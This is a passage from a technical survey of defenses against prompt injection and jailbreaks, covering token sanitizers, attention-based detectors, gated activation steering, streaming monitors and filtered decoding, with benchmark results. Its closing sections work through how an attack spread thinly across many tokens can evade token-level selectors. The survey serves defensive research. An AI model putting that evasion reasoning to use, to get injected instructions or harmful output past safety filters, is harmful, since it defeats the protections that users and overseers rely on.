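
The ASRs are low partly because most of the researchers' tests counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with the attacker's chosen words. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* criticizes this kind of check in evaluations of other defenses, because a model may do the user's task first and the attacker's afterward.

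### Learning the attention pattern from labels

Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also use attention, but they train a detector to interpret it. Their system, Rennervate, lets the model begin answering the user's request. It then records how much attention each input token receives from up to 32 response tokens, in every head of every layer. A network with fewer than a million parameters learns which response tokens and heads are informative, and estimates whether each input token belongs to an injection.

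Rennervate then averages these estimates over five neighboring tokens. This tends to remove isolated false alarms among clean tokens and catch tokens that the network missed in the middle of an injection. Rennervate reports an attack if it flags more than five tokens in a row. It can also delete every flagged token and return the cleaned text.

The network uses training labels instead of an artificial instruction like PISanitizer's. A model answering the user's question also attends to useful passages, so the network has to learn how attention to an injection differs. It also needs more of the response than PISanitizer does. On Dolly, one of the test models, its detection accuracy was 73 to 92 percent when given one response token and 94 to 98 percent when given sixteen. PISanitizer can manage with one token, perhaps because its instruction makes the model follow the injection immediately.

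Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 texts with injections and 10,000 without, and marked where each injection begins and ends. The injections ask simple questions, such as the name of the first month, so a correct answer in the output shows that the attack worked. On held-out texts, ASR was between 60.8 and 85.9 percent across the five models tested, and Rennervate reduced it to at most 0.2 percent on each. Asking GPT-3.5 to find and remove the injections left ASR at 8.2 to 10.3 percent. The protected models are old and small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

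The results were less uniform on five task combinations absent from the training data. With the five models each tested on all five combinations, ASR was below 15 percent in 24 of 25 cases. In the remaining case, on Llama 3, it fell only from 88.2 to 23.9 percent.

The loss of utility was more serious. Zhong and colleagues had a judge compare results from the cleaned texts with those from the original, uninjected texts, so a win rate of 50 percent means no loss. The win rate was 44 to 47 percent on the main dataset but only 2 to 17 percent when the user had asked for grammar correction. In these tests, each injection also contained data, such as sentences for the model to compare, and Rennervate often removed the instruction but left some of the data behind. When the injections had no such data, the win rates for grammar correction rose to only about 20 percent, because one wrongly deleted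 word can spoil a corrected sentence.

PISanitizer had a similar problem in a test where the injections carried data. ASR fell from 75 percent to 0, but utility recovered only to 0.67, compared with 0.76 without an attack. The malicious code that CommandSans left in BIPIA is a more dangerous example. All three systems search for instructions, so they can leave behind other material from the attacker that still does damage.

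### Labels, access and wrong deletions

The three systems make different demands on whoever deploys them.

| | CommandSans | PISanitizer | Rennervate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 4,000 harmless texts, plus artificial attacks in the extended version | None | About 100,000 texts, most with marked injections |
| Model access | None | Attention weights of an open-weight model | Attention weights of the protected model or a local substitute |
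| Use of neighboring tokens | As context for each label | Deletes a continuous run | Averages estimates over five tokens |

CommandSans is the easiest to add to an agent that runs on a closed model, because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. PISanitizer can also protect closed models, because it uses a separate open-weight model to do the cleaning. Rennervate was designed to read the protected model's attention, which users of a hosted model can't see. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these users run a small substitute model locally. This would find injections only to the extent that the two models respond to them similarly.

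The attention-based systems depend more on the assumption that injected tokens are adjacent. *PISanitizer* tested a version that decides whether to delete each token separately instead of deleting runs of tokens. A low threshold stopped nearly all attacks but reduced utility on clean texts from 0.59 to 0.54, while a high threshold preserved utility but let 16 percent of attacks through. Deleting runs kept utility at 0.59 and let 1 percent of attacks through, so the assumption helps considerably against ordinary attacks. Removing Rennervate's averaging step lowered its detection accuracy on Dolly by between 0.4 and 8.9 percentage points.

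SONAR, the system in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach*, uses a model trained to recognize contradictions to find sentences that conflict with the user's request. It then adds suspicious neighboring sentences to the selection and deletes everything from the first selected sentence to the last, including any harmless sentences in between. When no sentence stands out, SONAR still selects the most suspicious one, so, like top-k selection, it can remove text from a clean document.

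*SPILLWAY* (2026) combines limits on an agent's actions with a sanitizer that uses fixed rules and no model. When a clause in a tool output addresses the agent about its task, the sanitizer replaces everything from there to the end of the output with a placeholder. This removes the rest of the injection, along with any useful data after it. Another of its rules matches the injection template of the benchmark used to test it, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the sanitizer stops differently worded attacks.

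The harm from a wrong deletion depends on what kind of text the selector mistakes for an attack. PISanitizer looks for anything a model might obey, including instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack, it lowered utility from 0.82 to 0.71. In 11 of the 13 harmful cases the researchers examined, it had deleted a legitimate instruction that the task required, such as a bill's request to pay a particular account. CommandSans is designed to leave such a request alone because the bill addresses a human. But if a user asked an agent to follow a setup guide written for AI agents, CommandSans would delete the guide's instructions.

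### Deletion compared with blocking

The blocking detector that Das and colleagues tested is an extreme case. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that the detector that comes with AgentDojo lowered GPT-4o's utility from 83.02 to 41.49 percent and let 7.95 percent of attacks succeed. Their own defense uses a language model to rewrite each tool output without the suspicious parts. With this defense, utility was 74.09 percent and no attack succeeded. They examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the defense. The rewriting was to blame in two. In the other seven, the rewritten output still contained what the agent needed, but the agent made a mistake.

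A second weakness of blocking is that detectors tend to recognize the style of known attacks. SEP, a benchmark used by Das and colleagues, hides harmless questions in data and checks whether the model answers them. The blocking detector barely lowered the share of hidden questions answered, from 68.25 to 67.54 percent, because the questions contain nothing malicious. The extended CommandSans lowered it to 5.65 percent. On InjecAgent, where the attacks open with emphatic demands to ignore earlier instructions, the detector did better than CommandSans, and less than 1 percent of attacks succeeded.

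Detectors also do poorly on long documents. In the *PISanitizer* tests, two detectors flagged every clean text, and a third missed between 50 and 99 percent of the attacked ones, depending on the task. Even a perfect detector would leave the user without an answer whenever someone had tampered with the document, whereas the user can still get an answer if the injected instructions are deleted.

Flaws in the benchmarks make it hard to say how large this advantage is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task requires, such as the amounts on a bill. No sanitizer can restore that information, so the benchmark understates how well an agent could work after a successful deletion. Correcting these tasks, along with scoring rules that failed agents for sending an extra message, raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87 to 72.19 percent with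 no defense. Agent Security Bench was more seriously flawed because it forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When the agent could choose its tools freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.58 to 9.25 percent.

### Comparisons from 2026

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defenses on the same 13 datasets, with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as the protected model. Several of these researchers also designed PISanitizer. The injected requests were to insert phishing links or advertisements, or to pretend that the service had failed. The direct attack contains only the request, while the combined attack adds several standard tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The table gives averages in percent.

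| Defense | What it does | Utility without attack | ASR, combined attack | ASR, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| PISanitizer | Deletes runs of tokens | 74 | 4 | 11 |
| DataFilter | Rewrites the text | 63 | 22 | 37 |
| PromptArmor | Asks a model to find and remove injections | 74 | 58 | 50 |
| SecAlign++ | Retrains the protected model | 58 | 7 | 4 |
| PIGuard | Blocks | 72 | 22 | 27 |
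| PromptGuard | Blocks | 66 | 25 | 30 |
| DataSentinel | Blocks | 55 | 12 | 26 |
| Attention Tracker | Blocks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight defenses, PISanitizer best balances utility and security, but these attacks are static, and an adaptive attack succeeded far more often against it. PIGuard shows that blocking need not ruin utility when there is no attack, but it lets more than a fifth of attacks through. The direct attack succeeds less often than the combined attack against an unprotected model, but more often against PISanitizer. This may be because a plainly worded request draws less attention than one surrounded by commands to ignore everything else.

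Geng and colleagues got mixed results when they tested AI agents. PISanitizer reduced ASR from 42 to 7 percent on AgentDojo and from 40 to 7 percent on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, where it also lowered utility from 56 to 43 percent. On WASP, which tests agents that browse the web, it did not lower ASR, which was 37 percent before and 38 percent after. DataFilter lowered ASR on WASP to 27 percent but cut utility from 62 to 6 percent.

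*Render Before Reading* (2026), which proposes turning untrusted text into images as a defense, compares older sanitizers on newer models. It counts an attack as successful if any of three wordings works. Without a defense, the attack success rate was 87.5 percent on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 71.4 percent on Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6. PromptLocate, which deletes the spans it identifies as injected, lowered the rate to 85.7 percent on GPT-5.4 and left it unchanged on Kimi-K2.6. DataFilter lowered the rates to 12.5 and 17.9 percent, respectively, but reduced utility by 9 to 12 points.

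In the *PISanitizer* tests, PromptLocate had held ASR to 7 percent or less but greatly reduced utility. It relies on the detector DataSentinel, which flagged every long text in those tests, including harmless ones. In *Render Before Reading*, DataSentinel alone left ASR at 59 to 70 percent. A sanitizer's score on one benchmark is thus a poor guide to its score on another. Neither 2026 comparison includes CommandSans or Rennervate, so the evidence for those two comes mainly from the teams that built them.

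## Deciding token by token during generation

Token Highlighter and the injection sanitizers alter the input before the model replies. Other gated defenses act while the model is writing, so they can also consider what it has written so far. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeRI* that the input alone does not determine whether a reply will be harmful, because the same request may produce a refusal in one run and usable details in another. An attacker also has less control over the reply than over the prompt.

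Many of these defenses use activation steering, h′ = h + m·α·v, where v is the direction, α the strength and m the gate. A common way to find v is to average the activations for examples of the wanted behavior and subtract the average for examples of the unwanted one. If m is always 1, steering also changes replies to harmless requests, so designers have made m increasingly selective, from one value for a whole reply to a separate value for every number in the activation.

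### From one gate per reply to one per dimension

Steering a model toward refusal can make it refuse everything. To prevent this, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a condition. Their method, CAST, has a behavior vector v that produces refusals and a condition vector c that represents the kind of content that should trigger them. In the usual case,

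m = 1 if cos(h, c) > θ, and m = 0 otherwise.

In CAST, the designer picks the threshold θ, the layer where the check happens, and whether similarity must be above or below θ. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which describes an implementation with the official code, the check runs only while the model processes the prompt. CAST therefore makes one on-or-off decision for the whole reply.

If that decision is wrong, the user can lose the entire answer. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) compared CAST with their own method, FGAS, which also makes one decision per query. They tested both on five existing jailbreak methods, none of which adapted to the gates, and on a set of school-level math problems. The figures are percentages.

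| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, CAST | ASR, FGAS | Math, no defense | Math, CAST | Math, FGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | 33.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 84.7 | 24.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 91.3 |

CAST stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemma3-4B, but it also made the model fail most of the math problems. In one example, a model using CAST refused a question about how many grams of potato chips fit into a daily calorie limit, on the grounds that food could cause harm. Luo and colleagues attribute these failures to the activations that CAST reads, which mix information from many layers and positions. FGAS instead reads the output of one layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. It averages this output over the whole query and checks whether the result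 is closer to the average for harmful queries or for harmless ones. Poor settings may also explain part of CAST's loss of accuracy on Gemma, since Lee and colleagues describe CAST, their method, as highly sensitive to its settings, and it lost little accuracy on the other two models.

An accurate gate also allows stronger steering. When Luo and colleagues varied the strength of FGAS on Qwen3-8B, performance on harmless tasks barely changed, because the gate rarely opened during those tasks. Stopping one of the five attacks took at least twice the strength that was enough to stop another.

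Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the on-or-off decision with a number between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer. Their method, DSAS, can control any kind of steering. If T(h) is the fully steered activation, the model continues with

h′ = (1 − m)·h + m·T(h).

When T(h) = h + α·v, this simplifies to h + m·α·v, so a token with m = 0.3 receives 30 percent of the usual shift.

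A small classifier at each layer, trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, determines the value of m. It learns from each sentence's average activation because the training data has no labels for which tokens are toxic, but it scores single tokens during generation. If it learns nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5 and every token receives about half the push, so DSAS behaves like weaker ordinary steering.

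To compare methods fairly, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues allowed each only a small loss of fluency and knowledge. On Qwen 2.5-7B, toxicity was 29.39 percent without steering, 14.19 percent with one standard method applied to every token, and 9.79 percent when DSAS controlled that method. CAST reached 11.13 percent. On Gemma 2 2B, steering every token already cut toxicity from 18.53 to 4.51 percent, and DSAS lowered it only to 3.48 percent.

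An experiment that steered a model away from bananas and toward refusals shows the benefit for harmless text more clearly. A fairy tale about an old man in a forest turned into remarks about programming when the steering had no gate, but remained a story about an old man with DSAS.

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, gate each dimension, meaning each of the individual numbers that make up an activation. They reason that many dimensions carry no information about toxicity, and that others may already have a harmless value, so pushing them only disturbs the model. Their update is

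h′ = h + α·g·(a ⊙ b) ⊙ v,

where g is the token gate from CAST or DSAS, a and b hold a 0 or 1 for each dimension, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry.

The designer computes the entries of a once, by measuring how often a random example of unwanted text has a higher value in each dimension than a random example of wanted text. A result of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, GAPS keeps only dimensions that score below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. GAPS recomputes the entries of b at every step. It fits one bell curve to a dimension's values on unwanted text and another to its values on wanted text, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. If the unwanted curve has an average of 3, the wanted curve has an average of 1, and both have the same spread, GAPS steers the dimension when its value is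 2.5 but not when it is 1.2.

On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52 percent of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52 percent with DSAS alone and 0.48 percent with DSAS and GAPS together, at the same limit on lost capability. Adding GAPS to CAST lowered the rate from 3.70 to 2.14 percent. Fereidouni and colleagues credit most of the gain to b, which fits three of their four tests with CAST. In the fourth test, which measured toxicity on Gemma-3, using a alone did slightly better than using b alone. They also treat CAST as a gate on each token, so their CAST figures may not apply to the version that decides once per prompt.

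### The same budget spent on different tokens

The methods in these comparisons also differ in how many tokens they steer and how strongly, so the comparisons do not isolate the value of choosing the right tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues removed those differences in *Right Token, Right Time*. Every gate in their main experiment used the same direction, layer, strength and token budget, so only the choice of tokens varied.

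They tested two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: making continuations less toxic, more fearful or sadder. To find a direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, many of which match a recognizable concept. They took the ten features whose activity differed most between, for example, toxic and neutral text, added up their directions and scaled the sum to length 1. Separate classifiers then scored the continuations.

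Both of their gates measure how well the current activation already matches the wanted behavior. If u is the direction of that behavior, the alignment of token t is the inner product hₜ·u. For toxicity, v points toward toxic text and α is negative, so u = −v. The first gate, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers the least aligned tokens:

mₜ = 1 if hₜ·u ≤ τ, and mₜ = 0 otherwise.

The researchers set τ to meet the budget. CFP has no memory, so it treats a brief dip in an otherwise suitable passage the same as one token in a long slide toward toxic text.

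Closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS) keeps a record of recent tokens. It first converts alignment to a standard scale, where ŝₜ = 0 is the usual level and each unit is one standard deviation. It then compares ŝₜ with a target s*, updates a running average of the shortfall and turns both into a probability:

eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β)·ēₜ₋₁ + β·eₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚ·eₜ + κᵢ·ēₜ, cut off at 0 and 1.

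The gate opens with probability pₜ. Eshraghi and colleagues set s* to 0.75, β to 0.2, κₚ to 1.0 and κᵢ to 0.2, and adjusted p₀ to meet the budget. With this β, the running average covers roughly the last five tokens.

Suppose p₀ is −0.6, an invented value, and the running average starts at 0. If a token falls short by eₜ = 1, the average rises to 0.2 and the steering probability is −0.6 + 1.0 + 0.04 = 0.44. If the next four tokens fall equally short, the probability reaches 0.53 by the fifth token, and it approaches 0.60 if the shortfall continues. Later tokens in a lasting drift are therefore more likely to be steered than a token in an isolated dip of the same size.

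Steering changes later activations, which in turn change later gates, so CLABS is a feedback loop that could in principle swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues analyzed a simplified version in which

ŝₜ₊₁ = φ·ŝₜ + (1 − φ)·b + g·mₜ + noise,

where φ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering and g is the effect of steering one token. They proved that this loop settles down if κₚ and κᵢ stay within certain limits. The remaining average shortfall is N / (1 − φ + g·(κₚ + κᵢ)), where N does not depend on κₚ or κᵢ. Giving the running average more weight thus shrinks the shortfall without removing it. The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero, which is reasonable for ordinary text but not for text that an attacker has written to push alignment one way.

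At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed behavior two to three times as much as a gate that picked tokens at random. They had a similar advantage over gates that steer wherever the model is uncertain about its next token, so uncertainty seems to be a poor guide to where steering helps. The differences narrowed as budgets grew, because gates that may steer nearly every token choose mostly the same ones.

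The gap can still be wide at a budget of one half. Eshraghi and colleagues tested the components of CLABS separately on Gemma 2 2B, using shorter continuations of at most 64 tokens. The table includes perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. More fluent text has lower perplexity.

| Rule for steering half the tokens | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 8.4 |
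| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current shortfall only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

CLABS reduced toxicity twice as much as steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Most of the improvement came from the current token's alignment, which CFP also uses. Adding the running average raised the reduction from 0.21 to 0.24, a small gain given that each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02. A designer with a moderate budget would lose little by using the simpler gate.

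The choice of tokens also affected how much damage steering did. Eshraghi and colleagues applied the toxicity direction to ordinary instructions and had a judge compare each reply with an unsteered one. With half the tokens steered on Gemma, the judge preferred the steered reply 57.1 percent of the time for CFP, 56.2 percent for CLABS and 50.1 percent for random choice. With every token steered, the figure was 43.2 percent, and perplexity rose from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a token that is already on target gains little, but it still moves the token away from the activations the model learned to handle.

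Some kinds of steering still did harm even when the tokens were chosen well. When replies were steered in the fear direction with the same budget, the judge preferred the CFP replies only 46.9 percent of the time and the CLABS replies 44.6 percent.

### Why a random half can be enough

An earlier study by an overlapping team seems to suggest that choosing tokens hardly matters. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with a fixed probability, regardless of its content. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all, so a better selector could add at most the remaining 5 percent.

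The two findings are compatible because steering one token also affects those that follow, as the model builds on what it has just written. With random choice and a budget of one half, the chance that ten tokens in a row go unsteered is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. With a budget of one tenth, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the model has more opportunity to drift, and a gate that reacts to drift has an advantage. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, since neither study measured how long the effect of steering a token lasts.

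How much random choice achieves also depends on the model and the task. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that on Llama, random choice had to steer 70 percent of the tokens to recover just over 75 percent of the full effect on fear and sadness. In *Right Token, Right Time*, CLABS recovered 89 to 92 percent of the full effect on the same emotions by steering about half the tokens. The Gemma results above also show a large gap on toxicity when half the tokens are steered, so the 95 percent figure does not hold generally.

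The best steering strength α rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so steering fewer tokens more strongly can partly replace steering many tokens mildly. The comparison of CFP and CLABS with random choice had to hold α fixed to isolate the effect of selection. With a higher α at small budgets, random choice might fall less far behind, although CFP and CLABS might improve too.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* also tried to exploit the influence of early tokens by steering an opening block of 32 or 64 tokens, with one coin flip for the whole block. For fear on Llama, randomly steering each token with probability one half had about twice the effect of the 32-token block. Part of this difference may be due to the number of tokens steered, because the block method steers nothing after the opening.

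Neither study included an attacker. The toxicity prompts came from a standard collection of text openings that were not written to mislead a gate. The results therefore measure what good selection gains when the text does not adapt to the selector. They also indicate that a defense depends most on its selector at small budgets. Random selection has a separate security advantage, since an attacker cannot predict which tokens it will choose.

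### Stopping the reply or switching on a safety module

A gate can trigger interventions other than steering. *HiddenGuard* (2024), an early example, redacts harmful tokens from a reply as the model generates it, so the user still receives the rest.

The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) present in *From Judgment to Interference*, ends the reply instead. A separate model reads along and gives each new token a score cⱼ, the estimated probability that it is harmful in light of the prompt and the reply so far. Generation stops at token i once

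(the number of tokens j ≤ i with cⱼ ≥ θ) ≥ k.

The threshold θ applies to single tokens, and k is the number of harmful tokens that the operator tolerates before stopping.

Requiring several flagged tokens before intervening helps because a monitor has many chances to make a mistake in a long reply. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, independently of the others. In a harmless reply of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 39 percent, of at least two, 9 percent, and of at least three, 1.4 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the improvement would be smaller in practice, but Li and colleagues saw the same pattern. As they raised the required count k toward ten, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

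Training such a monitor requires labels for single tokens, but Li and colleagues found no reliable way to identify which words are harmful. They had a language model label whole sentences, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. The monitor therefore learns to count content words in harmful sentences more than to pinpoint dangerous words. This may suit a rule that adds up evidence over several tokens, but it would be imprecise for a defense that redacts individual words.

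Li and colleagues also trained the monitor to predict whether the complete reply would turn out harmful, which helped it classify unfinished text. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 97.9 percent, almost the same as the 98.2 percent of a similar detector run on complete replies. The F1 of a 7-billion-parameter detector for complete replies fell from 92.8 to 78.6 percent when it was applied to each unfinished version, mainly because it flagged too many harmless replies. The monitor processed an average of 18 percent of a harmful reply before stopping it, and a user watching the text appear may already have read that part.

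SafeRI lets the reply continue but changes the model that writes it. Ma and colleagues train a small add-on to the weights of a vision-language model, known as a LoRA module, to turn an unsafe reply into a safe one. If W is a weight matrix in one of the chosen layers, the model uses

W′ = W + m·s·BA,

where B and A are the module's small matrices, s is a scaling factor and m is the gate. With m = 0, the model works with exactly its original weights.

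A recognizer reads the last layer's activation at each step and estimates the risk that the reply is about to become unsafe. If the risk exceeds 0.8, the module switches on for the next eight tokens. The module acts one token late because the model has already computed the current token's probabilities when the recognizer produces its estimate. For example, if the risk exceeds 0.8 at token 20, the module affects tokens 21 to 28. If the risk exceeds 0.8 again at token 25, the module stays on through token 33.

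To create the training data, Ma and colleagues cut unsafe replies just before the first clearly risky token, then added a short transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe ending. The recognizer learns to flag the cut point, and the module learns to write what follows. They acknowledge that the right place to cut is often unclear because a reply can become harmful gradually.

They also tested the same module with the gate always open, which separates the module's errors from the gate's. HADES is a benchmark of jailbreaks that use specially made images, and XSTest mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The general score averages three tests of image understanding. All figures are percentages.

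| Model | Measure | No module | SafeRI | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | HADES, ASR | 5.11 | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | XSTest, correct behavior | 90.50 | 90.50 | 81.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General score | 67.85 | 67.64 | 60.44 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | HADES, ASR | 4.13 | 4.32 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | XSTest, correct behavior | 89.56 | 85.50 | 81.10 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | General score | 59.45 | 58.93 | 54.84 |

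On Qwen, the gate avoids nearly all of the module's drawbacks and keeps about two thirds of its protection against HADES. On Llama, the always-on module halves the ASR, but the gated version does not lower it. The module can fix some of those replies, so the gate must have opened too late, too briefly or not at all. SafeRI did raise Llama's share of safe replies to plainly worded harmful requests from 90.50 to 93.27 percent.

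Ma and colleagues separately tested the recognizer on pairs of answer openings, one safe and one unsafe, for the same question. It flagged 92 percent of the unsafe openings, and 88.5 percent of the openings it flagged were unsafe. Because both openings in a pair answer the same question, this is good evidence that the recognizer responds to the reply and not only to the topic.

SafeRI's performance is sensitive to its settings, though. Averaged over five benchmarks of safety and ability, it did worse than the unprotected Qwen model at risk thresholds of 0.7 and below, and better at 0.8 and 0.9. Lengthening the window from eight to twelve tokens eliminated the average gain in safety, although a longer correction should, if anything, make replies safer. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.8 and a window of eight tokens because these settings scored best on benchmarks that also appear in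 their main results, so SafeRI may do somewhat worse on new data.

### Filtering the candidates for the next token

A defense can also restrict which token comes next, without changing the model's activations or weights. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of a partial reply as the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the model continues as usual. The filter removes every candidate token that would bring V below a threshold c, and the model samples from the rest.

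Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and would lead to values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. With c = 0.6, the filter removes the second candidate and rescales the others to 0.71 and 0.29, keeping their ratio the same. Earlier methods instead raise or lower every candidate's probability according to its value, so they alter the model's choices even when all the candidates are safe.

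The filter comes with a mathematical limit on unnecessary interventions, which a short argument can reproduce. Consider all the replies during which the value drops below c at some point. At that moment, each has less than a probability c of ending safely. For every such reply that ends unsafely, fewer than c/(1 − c) therefore end safely. If p is the probability that the model answers the prompt safely, unsafe replies make up 1 − p of the total, which gives

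share of safe replies disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

For a prompt with p = 0.9, the limit is 2.8 percent at c = 0.2, 11 percent at c = 0.5 and 44 percent at c = 0.8. Einbinder and colleagues prove the result for a whole population of prompts. They also prove that filtering by the true value never makes replies less safe on average.

In practice nobody knows the true value, so a small network estimates it from the model's activations. The formula may fail when it uses this estimate, so the designer instead sets the threshold on a sample of safe replies, such that the filter disturbs no more than a chosen share of them. This second guarantee holds only if later prompts resemble the sample, and it limits only false positives. A filter could meet it and still miss every attack, because harmful tokens with high estimated values would pass.

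Einbinder and colleagues found that, at similar levels of safety, their filter kept replies closer to the original model's than three competing methods did. They then tested how much the filter depends on accurate estimates by adding random noise to them, with a standard deviation up to twice that of the estimates.

| Dataset | Harmless, no filter | Harmless, filter | Harmless, filter with strongest noise | Safe replies the filter may disturb |
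|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 65% |

The last column shows that, at these settings, the filter could interfere with 45 to 85 percent of the replies that were already safe, so it was not very selective. Einbinder and colleagues also used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label the estimator's training data and to judge the results, which may favor their filter.

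Surprisingly, the filter still helped when its estimates were mostly noise. This may be because it acts at every token, so even a slight preference for safer candidates adds up over a long reply while random errors cancel out. Errors that an attacker causes may not cancel out, since the attacker would try to raise the estimated value of every token that leads toward the harmful reply.

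## How a missed token becomes a failed defense

An attack gets through a gated defense if the selector misses it, or if the selector catches it and the intervention is too weak to stop it. Let c be the share of attacks that the selector catches, p the share of caught attacks that still do harm, and q the share of missed attacks that do harm. Then

attack success rate = c·p + (1 − c)·q.

The formula holds for any gated defense, but the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that 2 percent of caught attacks and 80 percent of missed attacks do harm. If the selector catches 95 percent of attacks, the success rate is

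0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.059,

or 5.9 percent. If attackers learn to avoid the selector and the catch rate falls to 40 percent, the success rate rises to 48.8 percent. A developer might respond by improving the intervention until only 1 percent of caught attacks do harm, but that lowers the success rate only to 48.4 percent. Even a perfect intervention would leave it at 48 percent.

How far a defense shrinks an embedding or how strongly it steers mainly affects p. These settings matter while the selector catches nearly every risky token, but they can't make up for a selector that attackers know how to evade.

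The value of q can also differ from the success rate of attacks in general. Suppose 80 out of 100 attacks would work on the unprotected model and the selector misses five. If all five are among the 80, the misses add five percentage points to the success rate, but if none are, they add nothing. The attribution-graph study of jailbreaks gives some reason to expect the worse case from selectors that look for concentrated influence.

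*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its measure of security, the fraction of all attacks that both would have worked and got past the defense. The defense refuses the whole input, so p is zero and every successful attack is one it missed. It refuses only if one classifier detects an injection and another predicts that the model would obey it. This avoids needless refusals when the model would have ignored the injection, but a miss by either classifier lets a working attack through.

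### Spreading the attack over more tokens

A token-level defense can also catch only part of an attack. In another invented example, each attack token has some influence on the reply, and the attack works if these influences add up to at least 10. The example favors the defender because the selector measures influence without error, masking a token removes all of its influence, and no harmless token in the text scores higher than the attack tokens.

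| Attack | Total influence | Left after masking the top 5 | Left after masking scores of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 tokens of 0.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 20 |

Both attacks have the same total influence, but only the dispersed one survives top-5 masking. The selector picks five of that attack's tokens, so counting an attack as caught whenever any part of it is picked would give a perfect catch rate, and the failure would show up in p instead.

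If an attack spreads a total influence A evenly over n tokens, masking the top k leaves A·(1 − k/n). The attack still works if

k/n ≤ 1 − 10/A.

With A = 20, the attacker needs at least twice as many tokens as the defense masks. With A = 12, the attacker needs at least six times as many, and with A = 10, the attack fails if any of its tokens are masked. Stronger attacks are therefore easier to spread across tokens. A threshold of 1 is easier to evade, since even the attack with A = 10 gets past it by using more than ten tokens.

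In a real model, influences do not simply add up, and dispersing an attack may weaken it. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

A defender can add up the scores of neighboring tokens. If the forty attack tokens are adjacent, any ten in a row sum to 5, so a threshold of 4 on ten-token windows catches the attack. But the invented scores for the harmless request "Please send the signed form to Maria before Friday noon" sum to 2.8, although no single word reaches 1, so a threshold of 2.5 would flag it. A threshold of 4 would not flag the request, but it would also miss an attack made of eighty tokens with an influence of 0.25 each. Ten-token windows of that attack sum to 2.5, less than the harmless request, so the defender would need longer windows to tell them apart.

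Statisticians call this detecting weak signals in noise. According to *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, a test based on the largest of n values flags only values more than about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, which is 3.5 for a text of 400 tokens. Suppose harmless scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each of forty attack tokens scores 0.4 above the harmless average. Each attack token is then only two standard deviations above average, too few to stand out among 400 tokens. But together the attack tokens raise the sum of all 400 scores by 16. If the scores vary independently, that sum has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √400 = 4, so the attack raises it by four standard deviations.

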